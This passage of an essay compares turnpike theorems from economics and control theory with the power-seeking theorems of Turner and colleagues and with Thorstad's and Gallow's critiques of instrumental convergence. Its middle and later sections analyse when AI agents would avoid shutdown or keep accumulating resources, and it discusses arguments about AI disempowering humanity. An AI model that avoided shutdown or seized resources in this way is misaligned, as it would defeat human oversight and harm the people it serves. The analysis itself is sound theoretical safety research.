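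Harry Markowitz, the founder of modern portfolio theory, replied that Samuelson keeps the utility of final wealth the same as the horizon grows. If investors instead have a fixed utility for the rate of growth they achieve, the log portfolio is best in the long run. The standard deviation of the log investor's growth rate is 2.5 percentage points over 100 years, but only 0.25 points over 10,000 years. Since almost no uncertainty is left by then, anyone who prefers a higher growth rate to a lower one should choose the log portfolio, whatever their taste for risk. So there is a turnpike for all investors who care about growth rates, but it does not extend to investors who care about final wealth.

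The physicist Ole Peters went further in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*. He argued that the logarithm arises from averaging growth over time for a single investor, instead of averaging wealth over all possible outcomes, and so isn't a matter of taste. This explains what is special about the log portfolio, but it doesn't give Harriet a reason to change her mind. She can know exactly how fast each portfolio grows over time and still prefer hers, because she wants protection from the outcomes in which growth falls short.

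### What the investors still share

Investors with different risk aversion may still hold risky assets in the same proportions. Suppose we add a second risky asset, independent of the original, with the same volatility and an excess return of 3%. The log investor puts 125% of wealth into the original asset and 75% into the new one, while the investor with a risk aversion of 5 puts in 25% and 15%. Both hold the two assets in a ratio of 5 to 3 and differ only in how much risk they take overall.

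This agreement depends on stable market conditions. If interest rates or expected returns change over time, investors also want assets that protect them against worsening conditions. How much protection they want depends on their risk aversion, and the log investor wants none. Investors with different risk aversion may then hold different mixes of risky assets as well as different amounts.

Under risk, portfolios therefore converge only among investors in the same class of risk attitude. Knowing an agent's final goal may not help much to identify its class. A machine that wants paperclips might value their number, the square root of that number or its logarithm, and each version would keep a different share of its resources at risk over any horizon. But a paperclip maker and a diamond maker with the same risk aversion at high wealth would hold nearly the same portfolio at the start of a long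 plan, if paperclips and diamonds each have a fixed price.

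## Does the pattern hold in control problems in general?

An airliner's pilots are busy during take-off and landing and change little during the cruise in between. Trélat and Zuazua use this as an everyday example of a turnpike outside economics. The mathematics behind it is optimal control, the study of how to steer a system over time at the lowest cost. The state $x(t)$ describes the system at time $t$, for instance an aircraft's height and speed. The control $u(t)$ is what the planner can adjust, such as the thrust of the engines. The dynamics $x'=f(x,u)$ give the speed at which the state changes, and the planner minimises a running cost added up over the horizon:

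$$\int_0^T \ell(x(t),u(t))\,dt.$$

A planner with a running goal fits this description if the state is the stock of capital, the control is investment, and the cost is the negative of utility. We can therefore use control theory to check whether turnpikes depend on anything specific to economies.

### The simplest case

Suppose that the state is a single number, which the planner can move up or down at any speed, so $x'=u$. Being away from zero costs $x^2$ per unit of time, and moving costs $u^2$. The state has to go from 1 to 5 in 10 units of time. Moving there at a constant speed costs 105. The best plan costs 26. It lets the state fall almost to zero, keeps it there, and raises it to 5 at the end:

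$$x(t)=\frac{\sinh(10-t)+5\sinh t}{\sinh 10},\qquad \sinh t=\frac{e^t-e^{-t}}{2}.$$

Halfway through, the state is 0.04.

We can derive this path from the fact that no small change to it lowers the total cost. Raising the state slightly for a short time adds to the cost of being away from zero, in proportion to $2x$. The planner also has to move up a little faster before that time and a little slower after it, which changes the cost of moving in proportion to $-2u'$. The two effects must cancel, so $u'=x$. Since $x'=u$, it follows that $x''=x$.

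This equation has one decaying solution, $e^{-t}$, and one growing solution, $e^{t}$. Every optimal path is a mixture of the two, and the start and the target fix the proportions. Here the mixture is almost exactly

$$x(t)\approx e^{-t}+5e^{-(10-t)}.$$

The first term is the influence of the starting point and the second is the influence of the target, as with the paired roots Samuelson looked for in growth models.

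With a horizon of 10, the state is more than 0.1 from zero for 6.3 units of time, compared with 6.2 units for a horizon of 100. Raising the target from 5 to 50 changes the plan's initial speed by less than half a percent. With a horizon of 1, however, the state is 2.7 halfway through and never comes near zero.

### The exponential turnpike inequality

Trélat and Zuazua prove a general version for systems with any number of state variables, linear dynamics $x'=Ax+Bu$, and a cost that is quadratic in the distance from some desired state and control. If the horizon $T$ is long enough, the best plan satisfies

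$$D(t)\le C\,(d_0+d_1)\left(e^{-\nu t}+e^{-\nu(T-t)}\right).$$

Here $D(t)$ is the total distance of the state, the control and the planner's internal prices from their turnpike values at time $t$. The prices are what a small change in the state would be worth to the planner, so in the middle of long plans, agents with different targets also value such changes almost equally. On the right, $d_0$ is the distance from the start to the turnpike, and $d_1$ is the distance from the turnpike to the target. The term $e^{-\nu t}$ shrinks as the plan moves away from the start, and $e^{-\nu(T-t)}$ grows as the end approaches. The constants $C$ and $\nu$ depend on the dynamics and the cost function, but not on the horizon, the start or the target. A distant target therefore lengthens the closing phase very little. In the simplest case, where $\nu=1$, putting the target ten times as far from the turnpike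 adds 2.3 units of time.

The turnpike $(\bar x,\bar u)$ is the constant state and control that minimize the planner's running objective. This state may differ from the one the planner would like best. For example, suppose a room is $x$ degrees warmer than the street and loses heat in proportion to $x$, so $x'=-x+u$, where $u$ is the heating. The owner would like $x=4$, but heating costs $u^2$, so the running objective is $(x-4)^2+u^2$. Keeping the temperature constant requires $u=x$, and $(x-4)^2+x^2$ is smallest at $x=2$. The running goal thus determines the turnpike, as it did for economies, but the turnpike is a compromise between the state the planner prefers and the states the technology can maintain with little control.

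The proof works as in the simplest case. With $n$ state variables there are $n$ prices, and the equations for both have $n$ decaying and $n$ growing solutions. This is guaranteed if the controls can steer the state in every direction and the objective penalizes every departure from the desired state. Without such conditions, some solutions could neither decay nor grow, like the endless cycles in the economy where each good is made only from the other, and the target could then affect the path even at the start.

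*Partial Exponential Turnpike Phenomenon in Linear-Convex Optimal Control* (2026) relaxes these assumptions and examines which starting states allow a turnpike. It shows that the controls and the system's own dynamics must be able to cancel any constant drift, since otherwise the planner cannot hold any state constant. The starting state also matters. Suppose that part of the state doubles every hour and no control affects it. If that part starts at exactly zero, it stays there and the rest of the system can have a turnpike, but from any other start it grows without limit.

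Turnpike results are harder to prove for systems with random disturbances. According to *Uniform-in-time convergence and turnpike properties of linear-quadratic mean field control problems* (2026), Sun, Wang and Yong only recently gave the first rigorous turnpike results for linear-quadratic control with randomness, and results are still scarce for large populations whose members all face the same shocks.

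A planner can also use the inequality as a recipe: go to the turnpike, wait, and leave in time to reach the target. For long horizons, the cost of the best plan splits into separate parts. In the simplest case, getting from 1 to the turnpike costs 1, waiting there costs nothing, and getting from there to 5 costs 25, for a total of 26. If a planner following the recipe takes one unit of time for each journey, the total cost is 34. With three units for each, it is 26.1.

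### Dissipativity, or value loss without economics

For nonlinear systems, linear approximations give a turnpike theorem only for plans that stay in some neighbourhood of the steady state. A more general method uses strict dissipativity. Jan Willems introduced dissipativity in the early 1970s for systems that cannot give out more energy than they have stored and received. In a control problem, the stored "energy" is a number $S(x)$ attached to each state. Write $x^+$ for the state one period later. The problem is strictly dissipative if every feasible period satisfies

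$$\ell(x,u)-\ell(\bar x,\bar u)+S(x)-S(x^+)\ \ge\ \alpha(\|x-\bar x\|),$$

where $\alpha$ is zero at the turnpike and increases with the distance from it.

The left-hand side is the value loss. In the proofs by Gale and McKenzie, $S(x)$ was the value of the stocks at turnpike prices, which is a linear function of the stocks. Here $S$ may be curved, so the method also works for some problems in which a mixture of two good plans is a bad plan. The rest of the proof carries over if $S$ is bounded below and the planner can reach the turnpike with a limited loss of value.

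*Dissipativity and optimal control* (Grüne, 2021) gives an example that shows why the lower limit on $S$ is essential. A state doubles every period unless the planner pushes against it, so $x^+=2x+u$. The planner minimizes the sum of $u^2$ over all periods and must keep the state between $-2$ and $2$. The best long plan keeps the state near zero, where small pushes are enough, and stops pushing shortly before the end. Here $S(x)=-x^2/2$ works because the limits on the state keep $S$ from falling below $-2$. If the state could take any value, the planner would never push, the state would grow without bound, and there would be no turnpike.

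There are also results in the other direction. *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (Faulwasser and Grüne, 2020) reports that for discrete-time systems that the planner can steer freely enough, strict dissipativity is equivalent to a robust turnpike, one that both optimal and nearly optimal plans follow. For continuous time, *On Turnpike and Dissipativity Properties of Continuous-Time Optimal Control Problems* (Faulwasser, Korda and colleagues, 2015) proves that if the best plans have a turnpike in both state and control, no way of running the system has a lower long-run average cost than staying at the turnpike. So value loss is more than a convenient method of proof, because in the discrete-time systems, anyone who claims that all nearly optimal plans converge on one steady state is also claiming that a suitable $S$ exists.

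Finding $S$ can be difficult. Faulwasser, Korda and their co-authors used a computer to search for one in a model of a chemical reactor with three state variables, after replacing part of the model with a polynomial approximation, and found a polynomial of degree five. Trélat and Zuazua consider the condition "difficult (not to say impossible) to check on practical examples" when it must hold over the whole range of states.

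### Why plans leave the turnpike

Faulwasser and Grüne use a model of a fishery to identify three causes of a closing phase. Without fishing, the population can sustain a density of at most 5, and the turnpike is a density of 2.75. If the density is below the turnpike, the best plan is to stop fishing until the population recovers. The plan then holds the density at exactly 2.75 and ends with fishing at the maximum rate, because it gives no value to fish that remain after the last day. In a second version, the plan leaves the turnpike because the objective includes a reward for the final density. In a third, the plan must end at a prescribed density. Only the last two versions involve a target, so an agent may have a closing phase simply because its plan gives no value to what happens after it ends.

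A plan can have a flat stretch in the middle without following a turnpike. In a model of pandemic policy, *Optimal Control of Pandemic Dynamics via Model Predictive Control* (2026) compares plans that start with 0.1, 1, and 5 times the baseline number of infections. All three begin at the strictest lockdown allowed in the model and then reopen in steps. The paper describes this as a turnpike, but the lockdown lasts longer when there are more infections at the start, whereas the middle phase of a turnpike should lengthen with the horizon. Plans can also look alike simply because they reach the same limit on the control.

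### Several turnpikes

The static problem may have more than one solution, and then the planner's start can determine which turnpike the plan uses. Trélat and Zuazua study the system

$$x'=4x-1.0226\,x^3+u$$

with the cost $(x-1)^2+u^2$. The planner would like the state to be 1, but holding it there takes so much control that it costs 8.9 per unit of time. Two other steady states, at 0.059 and 1.961, cost only 0.94 each. In their calculations with a horizon of 2 and a final state of 1, plans that start below a critical value between 1.16 and 1.17 use the lower turnpike, and plans that start above it use the upper one.

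The target can matter in the same way. For some starting states between the two turnpikes, the best plan uses the lower one if the target is low and the upper one if it is high. A longer horizon does not remove this difference, because staying at either turnpike serves the running goal equally well and only the journeys to and from the turnpike differ. Agents with the same technology and running goal could then spend almost all their time in different states because their targets differ.

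Such a tie is fragile, though, and Trélat and Zuazua chose the coefficient 1.0226 to produce it. If one turnpike has even a slightly lower cost, the advantage of staying there grows with the horizon and eventually outweighs any difference in travel costs. The same system has a third steady state at $-1.925$, with a cost of 8.7 per unit of time, the lowest in its neighbourhood. From a start at $-2$ with no required final state, the best plan stays near $-1.925$ if the horizon is at most 2.3, but moves to 0.059 if the horizon is 2.31 or more.

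In other systems, no steady state is the turnpike. One of the survey's examples behaves like a frictionless pendulum. Its best steady state incurs a penalty of 0.5 per unit of time, while swinging freely along a certain circle incurs none. Over a horizon of 100, the total penalty is 52.4 for a plan that rests at the steady state and 45.7 for one that joins the circle. The gap grows with the horizon, so the best long plans spend most of their time circling. Agents with different targets share this circle but may be at different points on it at the same moment. The survey also describes systems whose best long plans move chaotically within a ring, without any discounting.

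### Agents that keep replanning

So far, the planner has made one plan and carried it out. Many industrial controllers use model predictive control instead. The controller plans over a fixed number of periods, carries out the first step, observes the new state, and plans again over the same number of periods. This corrects for errors and disturbances, and it avoids the heavy computation of a very long plan. Turnpikes help explain why it works. In many systems, the effect of a mistake in one period shrinks exponentially the further away in time it is, so the controller needs only a rough calculation of the distant part of each plan.

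Since the end of the plan keeps moving later, the controller may never carry out the closing phase. In Grüne's example of the state that doubles, every plan ends at $x=2$. With a horizon of 5, the controller settles at about 0.19. From there it plans to hold the state at 0.19 for one period and then let it rise to 0.28, 0.51, 1.01 and 2. It carries out the first step, which leaves the state at 0.19, and then makes the same plan again. With a horizon of 10, it settles at about 0.006.

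According to Grüne, a controller with a long enough horizon is guaranteed to approach the turnpike and stay close to it if the problem is strictly dissipative, the turnpike is within reach, and small changes of state near it have small effects on cost. The remaining distance shrinks as the horizon gets longer. If each plan must also end exactly at the turnpike, the controller converges to it.

An agent with a running goal loses little by skipping the closing phase. In another of Grüne's examples, an investor with capital $x$ receives $5x^{0.34}$ each period and divides it between consumption and new capital. The turnpike is 2.23 units of capital. Every finite plan ends with the investor consuming everything, but an investor who always plans five periods ahead holds 2.20 units forever and consumes 4.34 per period, almost the same amount as on the turnpike.

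For an agent with an end goal, the consequences are much worse. Suppose that a planner in the two-good economy, which can double every period, wants only good 1 after five periods but postpones the final date by one period after every step. Each plan ends with a stock of only good 1, but good 1 always makes up 51% of the stock after each step. The economy grows 1.93-fold per period, and the planner never gets the stock it plans for. An AI system that pursued an end goal in this way would keep gathering general resources without ever using them for the goal.

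A fixed final date prevents endless postponement. In Faulwasser and Grüne's version of the method for such problems, the planning horizon shrinks once it reaches that date, and the controller carries out the closing phase. Whether an agent postpones forever therefore depends on how it sets its horizon, not on replanning itself.

*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) contains an even simpler case. An agent can collect a single reward at any time, and the reward is $(k-1)/k$ if it collects in period $k$, so waiting always increases the reward slightly. An agent that looks ten periods ahead first plans to collect 0.9 in period 10, then 0.91 in period 11, and so on, and never collects anything. With a constant discount factor of 0.95, it would plan to collect 0.8 in period 5 and would still want to do so when period 5 came, because under constant discounting the passage of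 time does not change how the agent ranks two future dates. Other kinds of discounting can make the agent keep postponing again. In the simulations of *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017), an agent procrastinated under hyperbolic discounting, which reduces the weight of rewards steeply over short delays and gently over long ones.

A replanning agent with too short a horizon may never join the turnpike. For the planner who can leave a mix of goods that grows at 8% for one that grows at 10%, switching leaves it better off only after about 24 years. It stays in the slow mix for centuries if it always plans 10 years ahead, but switches permanently to the fast mix if it always plans 30 years ahead. Similarly, an agent near $-1.925$ in the system with several turnpikes would stay there indefinitely if it always planned 2 units of time ahead, even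 though the cost there is nine times the cost at the best steady state.

When the best long-run behaviour is a cycle, a controller that replans after every step may have no guarantee of converging to that cycle, as Müller (2019) explains in *Dissipativity in economic model predictive control*. The general guarantee requires the controller to carry out as many steps as the cycle has before replanning.

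## How do turnpike theorems compare with the power-seeking theorems?

While a turnpike theorem covers every goal in a limited class, Turner and colleagues let the agent have any goal and asked which behaviour is best for most goals. They used Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which an agent's actions move it between a finite number of states, either with certainty or with fixed probabilities. A reward function gives each state a number, which the agent receives in every period it spends there. The agent maximises the discounted sum of these rewards.

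The main example for the power-seeking theorems has eight states. From the starting state, the agent can shut down for good, enter a room on the left, or enter a room on the right, and it can never return to the starting state. Each room has an entrance and two further states. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either of these forever. In the left-hand room, it can stay in only one, because the other sends it back after one period.

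### Measuring power

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let $V^*_R(s)$ be the discounted total that the best plan collects from state $s$ when the reward function is $R$, and let $\beta$ be the discount factor. Then

$$\text{POWER}(s)=\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_R$ is the average over some probability distribution of reward functions. The agent collects $R(s)$ whatever it does next, so the formula leaves it out. A reward of 1 in every later period has a discounted total of $\beta/(1-\beta)$, and the fraction in front turns such totals into averages per period.

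Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. An agent that has shut down has only one possible future, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent in either of the two further states on the right can choose the better of two lasting options, so both states have a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. With $n$ lasting options within one step, POWER is $n/(n+1)$, so nine options give 0.9 and ninety-nine give 0.99. The lasting state on the left has a POWER of 0.59 at a discount factor of 0.9. This is above 1/2 because the agent can also collect a high reward in the neighbouring state, but only every other period.

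These numbers depend on the distribution. If the agent is certain to have a reward function that rewards only shutdown, the shutdown state has the highest possible POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a way to compare many distributions at once before they could say that shutdown generally gives an agent less power.

### What "most" means

The power-seeking theorems take a reward function and reassign its rewards to the states in every possible way. The resulting set of reward functions is called an orbit. For example, suppose an agent can shut down or move to one of two other lasting states, and the three rewards are 5, 2 and 1. There are six ways to assign them. Shutdown gets the 5 in two of these, so a patient agent shuts down in two cases and carries on in four.

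A comparison between two actions holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour one action as strictly favour the other. This definition allows ties and doesn't specify the size of the majority. It also applies to distributions of reward functions.

The proof pairs each reward function that makes going left better with one that makes going right better. It does this by swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their counterparts on the right. The agent can then do everything on the right that it could do on the left before, for the same rewards. The left-hand room now has the rewards from the right, but fewer ways to use them, so going right is better. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so in every orbit at least as many reward functions favour the right as the left.

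The general version, Proposition 6.9, applies when the agent's options after one action exactly copy part of its options after another, and when the agent can reach the states that follow these actions only by taking them. The action that keeps more options open is then optimal for most reward functions, at any discount factor. It also leads to more POWER under most distributions, provided the agent can't return to its starting point after the action with fewer options. Turner and colleagues admit that few environments have such exact symmetries.

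The majority can be small. If the eight rewards are independent uniform draws and the agent maximises its average reward over an endless future, going right is best in 47% of cases, going left in 29% and shutting down in 24%.

### Where patient agents end up

Theorem 6.13 needs less symmetry but covers only agents that maximise average reward, the limit as the discount factor approaches 1. Such an agent cares only about the state or cycle of states it ends up in, not about rewards along the way. The theorem compares two sets of these long-run patterns. If one set contains a copy of the other, and neither shares any states with the other patterns available to the agent, then most reward functions favour ending up in the larger set.

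Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state in which the agent can stay forever. For most reward functions, ending up somewhere else is at least as good. A robot that can stand still anywhere in a room will therefore tend not to stay on one particular spot forever, although it may cross that spot on its way. An agent can't leave shutdown, so to end up elsewhere it must avoid shutdown altogether. In Pac-Man, a player next to a ghost has one way to end the game at once and thousands of long-run patterns to choose from if it survives. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, even though few of them resemble the game's own score.

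These results concern where the agent ends up, and its route there may not pass through the states with the most POWER. In another of their examples, the agent chooses between a state with a POWER of 3/4 and one with 2/3. The first gives access to three lasting options and the second to only two of them. But the second state leads to those two more directly, and it is the better choice for two thirds of reward functions.

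In capital theory, a detour to the turnpike is worthwhile over a long horizon because the gain from faster growth compounds. Nothing compounds in the MDP example, so the detour through the more powerful state is suboptimal for the same two thirds of reward functions no matter how patient the agent is.

### Agents that do not choose the best action

Real systems rarely find an optimal policy, so Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to "parametrically retargetable" decision-makers, which he studied with Prasad Tadepalli. A decision-maker is retargetable if changing its parameters, for instance by swapping the rewards of two outcomes, can redirect it from one outcome to the other. The thesis also shows that a larger share of parameter settings leads to power-seeking when more power is at stake.

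Suppose an agent can choose between shutdown and 99 other outcomes, each with a different reward. An agent that always picks the highest reward shuts down for 1% of the members of any orbit. The same is true of agents that always pick the second-highest or the lowest reward. The counting works for all three because they are retargetable, meaning that swapping rewards between outcomes can change which outcome they pick. It fails for an agent that shuts down regardless of its rewards. Turner argues that useful training processes are often retargetable, since developers want to be able to train a system for many different tasks.

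### The conjecture about resources

None of these theorems is about gathering resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of other agents, when the discount factor is close to 1. Whether a counting argument supports this conjecture depends on how the model represents wealth.

Suppose a patient agent can hold between 0 and 9 units of wealth, and each period it can gain one unit, lose one unit, or stay at its current level. If these ten levels are the only states and all have different rewards, each level is best for a tenth of the reward functions in an orbit. An agent that starts with 5 units wants more wealth under 40% of these reward functions, less under 50%, and the same amount under 10%.

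Counting states gives a reason to expect accumulation only if greater wealth makes more states available. Suppose the agent can put each unit of wealth to one of ten uses, and every combination is a separate state. There are 10 states with one unit, 100 with two, and a billion with nine. About 90% of all states have the full nine units, so about 90% of reward functions give the agent a reason to accumulate as much as it can.

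The turnpike theorems derive accumulation from the fact that goods can produce more goods, not from counting states. They also assume that the planner always prefers more of what it wants, which is true of very few reward functions in an orbit. If we assign ten different rewards to ten levels of wealth, only one of the 3,628,800 possible assignments increases with wealth at every level. A result that holds for most of an orbit may therefore fail for the goals in a turnpike theorem, and vice versa, so neither kind of theorem implies the other.

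POWER becomes a poor measure of wealth as the agent becomes more patient. Turner and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent can move between two states in either direction in one period, the POWER of these states differs by at most $1-\beta$. A chain of 50 such moves can therefore change POWER by at most $50(1-\beta)$, or 0.05 at a discount factor of 0.999, so a poor agent that can become rich in 50 such moves has almost as much POWER as a rich one. As the discount factor approaches 1, POWER depends only on losses the agent can't reverse, which makes it better suited to analyzing shutdown than saving. A patient planner in capital theory, by contrast, still has a reason to go to the turnpike, because it loses value in every period it stays away.

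### Turnpikes in Markov decision processes

MDPs have turnpike theorems too, but most of them work differently from Radner's. Suppose several agents have the same running rewards but different end rewards, which depend on the state where the plan ends. *The turnpike theorems for Markov games* (Kolokoltsov and Yang, 2012) attributes the turnpike theorem for discounted problems of this kind to Shapiro, whose work on planning horizons dates from 1968. Under this theorem, if the horizon is long enough, the best first action is also a best action for an agent whose plan never ends, whatever the end reward.

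For example, suppose an agent has a discount factor of 0.9 and, without an end reward, its best first action is worth at least 1 more than any other over every long horizon. Now add an end reward between 0 and 100. With $n$ periods to go, the end reward is multiplied by $0.9^n$, so it can change the difference in value between two first actions by at most $100\times0.9^n$. This limit is 1.08 for 43 periods and 0.97 for 44, so no end reward in this range can change the best first action once the horizon reaches 44 periods. Even if end rewards can be as high as 100,000, 110 periods are enough.

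The more patient an agent is, the longer the horizon over which the end reward can affect its first action. At a discount factor of 0.99, this is possible until the horizon reaches 459 periods, and without discounting this argument gives no limit. In capital theory, by contrast, patience helps plans with running goals converge.

The end reward doesn't affect the agent's choice in the MDP example because discounting makes it too small to matter. In Radner's theorem, planners care only about their end goals, and planners with different end goals share a path because it serves all of those goals. Shapiro's result therefore gives little support to instrumental convergence. Its agents want the same things now and different things at a date they hardly care about, so they act alike because of the goals they share.

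Feinberg and He (2025), in *Properties of Turnpike Functions for Discounted Finite MDPs*, studied the "turnpike integer", the smallest number of periods such that, for any plan at least that long, every best first action is also best for an endless plan. It is finite for every discount factor below 1, but it can grow without limit as the discount factor approaches a value at which two policies are equally good.

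Suppose an agent can take 1 unit of reward now or 0.1 units in every period from now on. At a discount factor of 0.9, the two options are worth the same over an endless future. At 0.901, the stream is slightly better, but only an agent that plans at least 45 periods ahead would choose it. At 0.90001, the agent has to plan at least 88 periods ahead. Feinberg and He also show that for small enough discount factors, the turnpike integer is at most the number of states.

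Kolokoltsov and Yang obtain a turnpike without discounting, in games where two players jointly influence the next state and one player's loss is the other's gain. They assume that chance affects the next state in every period. For instance, there might be a 10% probability that the next state is drawn at random, regardless of the current state and the players' actions. The influence of the end reward on the first action then shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per period, as it does with a discount factor of 0.9, so 44 periods are again enough in the example.

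In a long game, the players' strategies stay close to fixed ones until near the end. Under further conditions, the probability of finding the game in each state also stays nearly constant in the middle of the game. The state keeps changing, so this turnpike is a probability distribution over states rather than a single state.

The assumption about chance fails in an environment with two states where an agent could stay for ever, because the agent's choice can settle its whole future. Turner and colleagues' results on shutdown are about such environments, and their agents avoid shutdown because it is permanent. In Kolokoltsov and Yang's games, nothing the players do is permanent, so they can ignore the distant end of the game.

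### The theorems side by side

| | Radner's theorem | Turnpikes in discounted MDPs | Power-seeking theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies between agents | The final stocks they want | The end reward | Which states have which rewards |
| What is held fixed | The technology | States, actions, running rewards and discount factor | States, actions and discount factor |
| Mechanism | Value loss away from the turnpike | Discounting of the end reward | Counting by symmetry |
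| Role of patience | None, since all reward comes on the final date | More patience requires a longer horizon | None for keeping options open; the results on where agents end up need average reward |
| Goals covered | All in the class, if the horizon is long enough | All end rewards of limited size, if the horizon is long enough | Most, in the sense of at least half of each orbit once ties are set aside |

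The difference between "all" and "most" affects what we can predict about an agent. If we know its end goal is of the kind Radner describes, we can predict the middle of its plan without knowing which goal it is. If we don't know whether the goal is of this kind, the theorem gives no probability that the prediction holds. The power-seeking theorems do give a probability, but only if we assume every way of shuffling the rewards is equally likely. Turner and colleagues point out that some members of an orbit may be much more likely than others.

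### Does counting goals predict behaviour?

The philosopher David Thorstad makes this one of his main objections in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He gives the example of someone who can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the two values produces a robber. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, most ways of shuffling the values produce a criminal of some kind. But this doesn't make it any more likely that the person could easily have become a criminal, because upbringing and moral learning do not shuffle values at random. Thorstad expects the same of an AI system that can learn what people value and has reasonably good training data.

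Thorstad (2024) called this problem "designer neutrality" in an earlier version of the argument, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. We want to know what will happen given the choices that developers make, and the theorems assume almost nothing about these choices. Turner and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They accept that developers try to specify good reward functions, but say that it may be hard to find ones that don't reward harmful power-seeking. According to the results on retargetable decision-makers, a training process that developers can steer towards many goals can also go wrong in many ways. Thorstad answers that the theorems don't show that choosing well is difficult, so this claim needs a separate argument.

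Thorstad also argues that developers could easily reverse the count by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of both rooms in Turner and colleagues' example, and most reward functions favour going there. One could reply that a capable agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them alike. Thorstad is sympathetic to this reply, but points out that anyone who makes it gives up the counting argument. If a thousand similar states should count as one, we can learn little from the number of states outside shutdown until we know how different they are.

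This objection does not affect turnpike theorems. Adding a million useless activities to an economy leaves its highest growth factor unchanged, and the best long plan doesn't use them. The objection about where goals come from still partly applies. Turnpike theorems don't assume that all goals are equally likely, but they also don't show how likely an AI system is to have a goal they cover.

Another of Thorstad's criticisms applies to both kinds of theorem. To support the fear that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity, an argument must show that many agents would seek enough power to do so, not just that they would find power useful or seek some of it. Thorstad would find more money useful, for example, but wouldn't rob a bank to get it. Similarly, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a state that seeks power need not wipe out its rivals, since it may care at least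 a little about their people. Turner and colleagues prove that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, but avoiding shutdown is a threat mainly if the agent is already doing something harmful. A turnpike theorem shows that a planner accumulates, but the planner is alone in the economy, so it has nobody to take resources from.

### Random desires and whole plans

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants the assumption that Thorstad rejects and asks what would follow from it. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. These desires assign a value to every complete history of the world, and each history's value is independent of the others. Gallow proves that, for any two actions in a one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one.

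With three or more actions, some can still be more likely than others to be best. Gallow finds three such biases: towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards actions that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or better technology. The biases he finds may also be small. In one example, three actions that leave different amounts to chance have a 38%, 33% and 29% probability of being chosen.

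If Sia commits to a complete plan at the start, the result about pairs also applies to plans. A reader of an online draft of the paper objected that instrumental convergence is about how plans begin. Suppose one first action leaves only one way to continue, and another leaves nine. In any pair of these ten plans, each is equally likely to be better, but the best of all ten starts with the second action 90% of the time. Gallow agreed that this kind of bias exists, but replied that plans with more choices may also leave more to chance, which counts against them. He did not know which effect would be stronger in a realistic case.

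The reader then proposed a case without either effect, in which a new technology makes every later action ten times as strong but adds no actions or uncertainty. The reader expected nearly all agents to acquire it first. This would be right if similar histories had similar values, because stronger actions would let the agent reach a wider variety of outcomes and find a better one. But Gallow assumes that all values are independent, so a large change is no more promising than a small one, and the technology has no advantage. Several readers thought this assumption unrealistic for this reason. One added that any probability distribution over goals is arbitrary, except the one that actual training produces.

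No turnpike theorem could hold for desires like Sia's, because for every plan there are some desires that make it the best one. Sia might dislike tractors, or growth itself. Turnpike theorems exclude such desires by assuming that the planner judges a plan by its final stocks, or by the utility it yields in each period. Within these limits, however, they account for what the planner gives up to pursue something, which Gallow rightly says many arguments leave out. He notes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he doesn't try to become one because it would take too much time.

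### Optimal policies and trained systems

Turner now doubts that his theorems should be applied to trained systems as he first intended. In an online exchange, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would need unlimited computation, so it has little in common with a skill that a network learns. He added that a trained network pursues whatever goals it has learned, which may differ from the reward function used in training. Turner first defended optimal agents as a useful simplification from which researchers could work towards more realistic ones. He later wrote that Ngo had been right, and that failing to listen to him was a serious error that made Turner's work much less useful. He still thinks the theorems are informative about the goals a system uses in its planning, but not about the reward functions developers train it on.

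The results on retargetable decision-makers answer part of this criticism, since they cover agents that choose badly. But they don't show which goals a network will learn.

Turnpike theorems also describe optimal plans, but value-loss proofs still work for somewhat worse plans. In the example from Radner's theorem where the comparison path secures a tenth of the upper limit, the best plan can use the inferior technique for at most 8 full periods. If an agent's plan achieves only half of what the best plan would, its final stocks are still worth at least a twentieth of the upper limit, and the same calculation gives a maximum of 11 such periods, however long the horizon. If the agent instead falls 1% further behind the best plan in every period, the maximum grows with the horizon, but only by about 4 for every 100 periods of the plan. An agent can therefore plan quite badly and still spend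 most of a long horizon near the turnpike, as long as the theorem covers its end goal.

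## What would the turnpike of a fully automated economy be?

Von Neumann assumed that labour never runs short. This is false in an economy with human workers, because industry can't manufacture them and extra factories would soon stand empty. If AI and robots did all the work, industry could build its own workforce and the model would fit much better. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used US industrial statistics to calculate the von Neumann path of such an economy in his online essay series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He found that the economy could double in size about once a year with the production methods of 2017. He also cites the turnpike theorem to argue that a planner with a long horizon would head for this path whatever it ultimately wanted.

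### The calculation

Input-output tables, which Leontief developed in the 1930s, record what each industry buys from every other industry. According to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), he used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure.

Binder's version of the 2017 tables has 398 sectors. Let $x$ list the yearly output of each sector in dollars. One matrix, $A$, gives the goods that a dollar of output uses up, such as the steel in a car. Another, $D$, gives the replacements for worn-out equipment, and a third, $K$, gives the stock of buildings and machines that a dollar of yearly output requires. If nobody consumes anything and every sector grows at the same rate $g$, output has to cover inputs, replacements and new capital:

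$$x = Ax + Dx + gKx.$$

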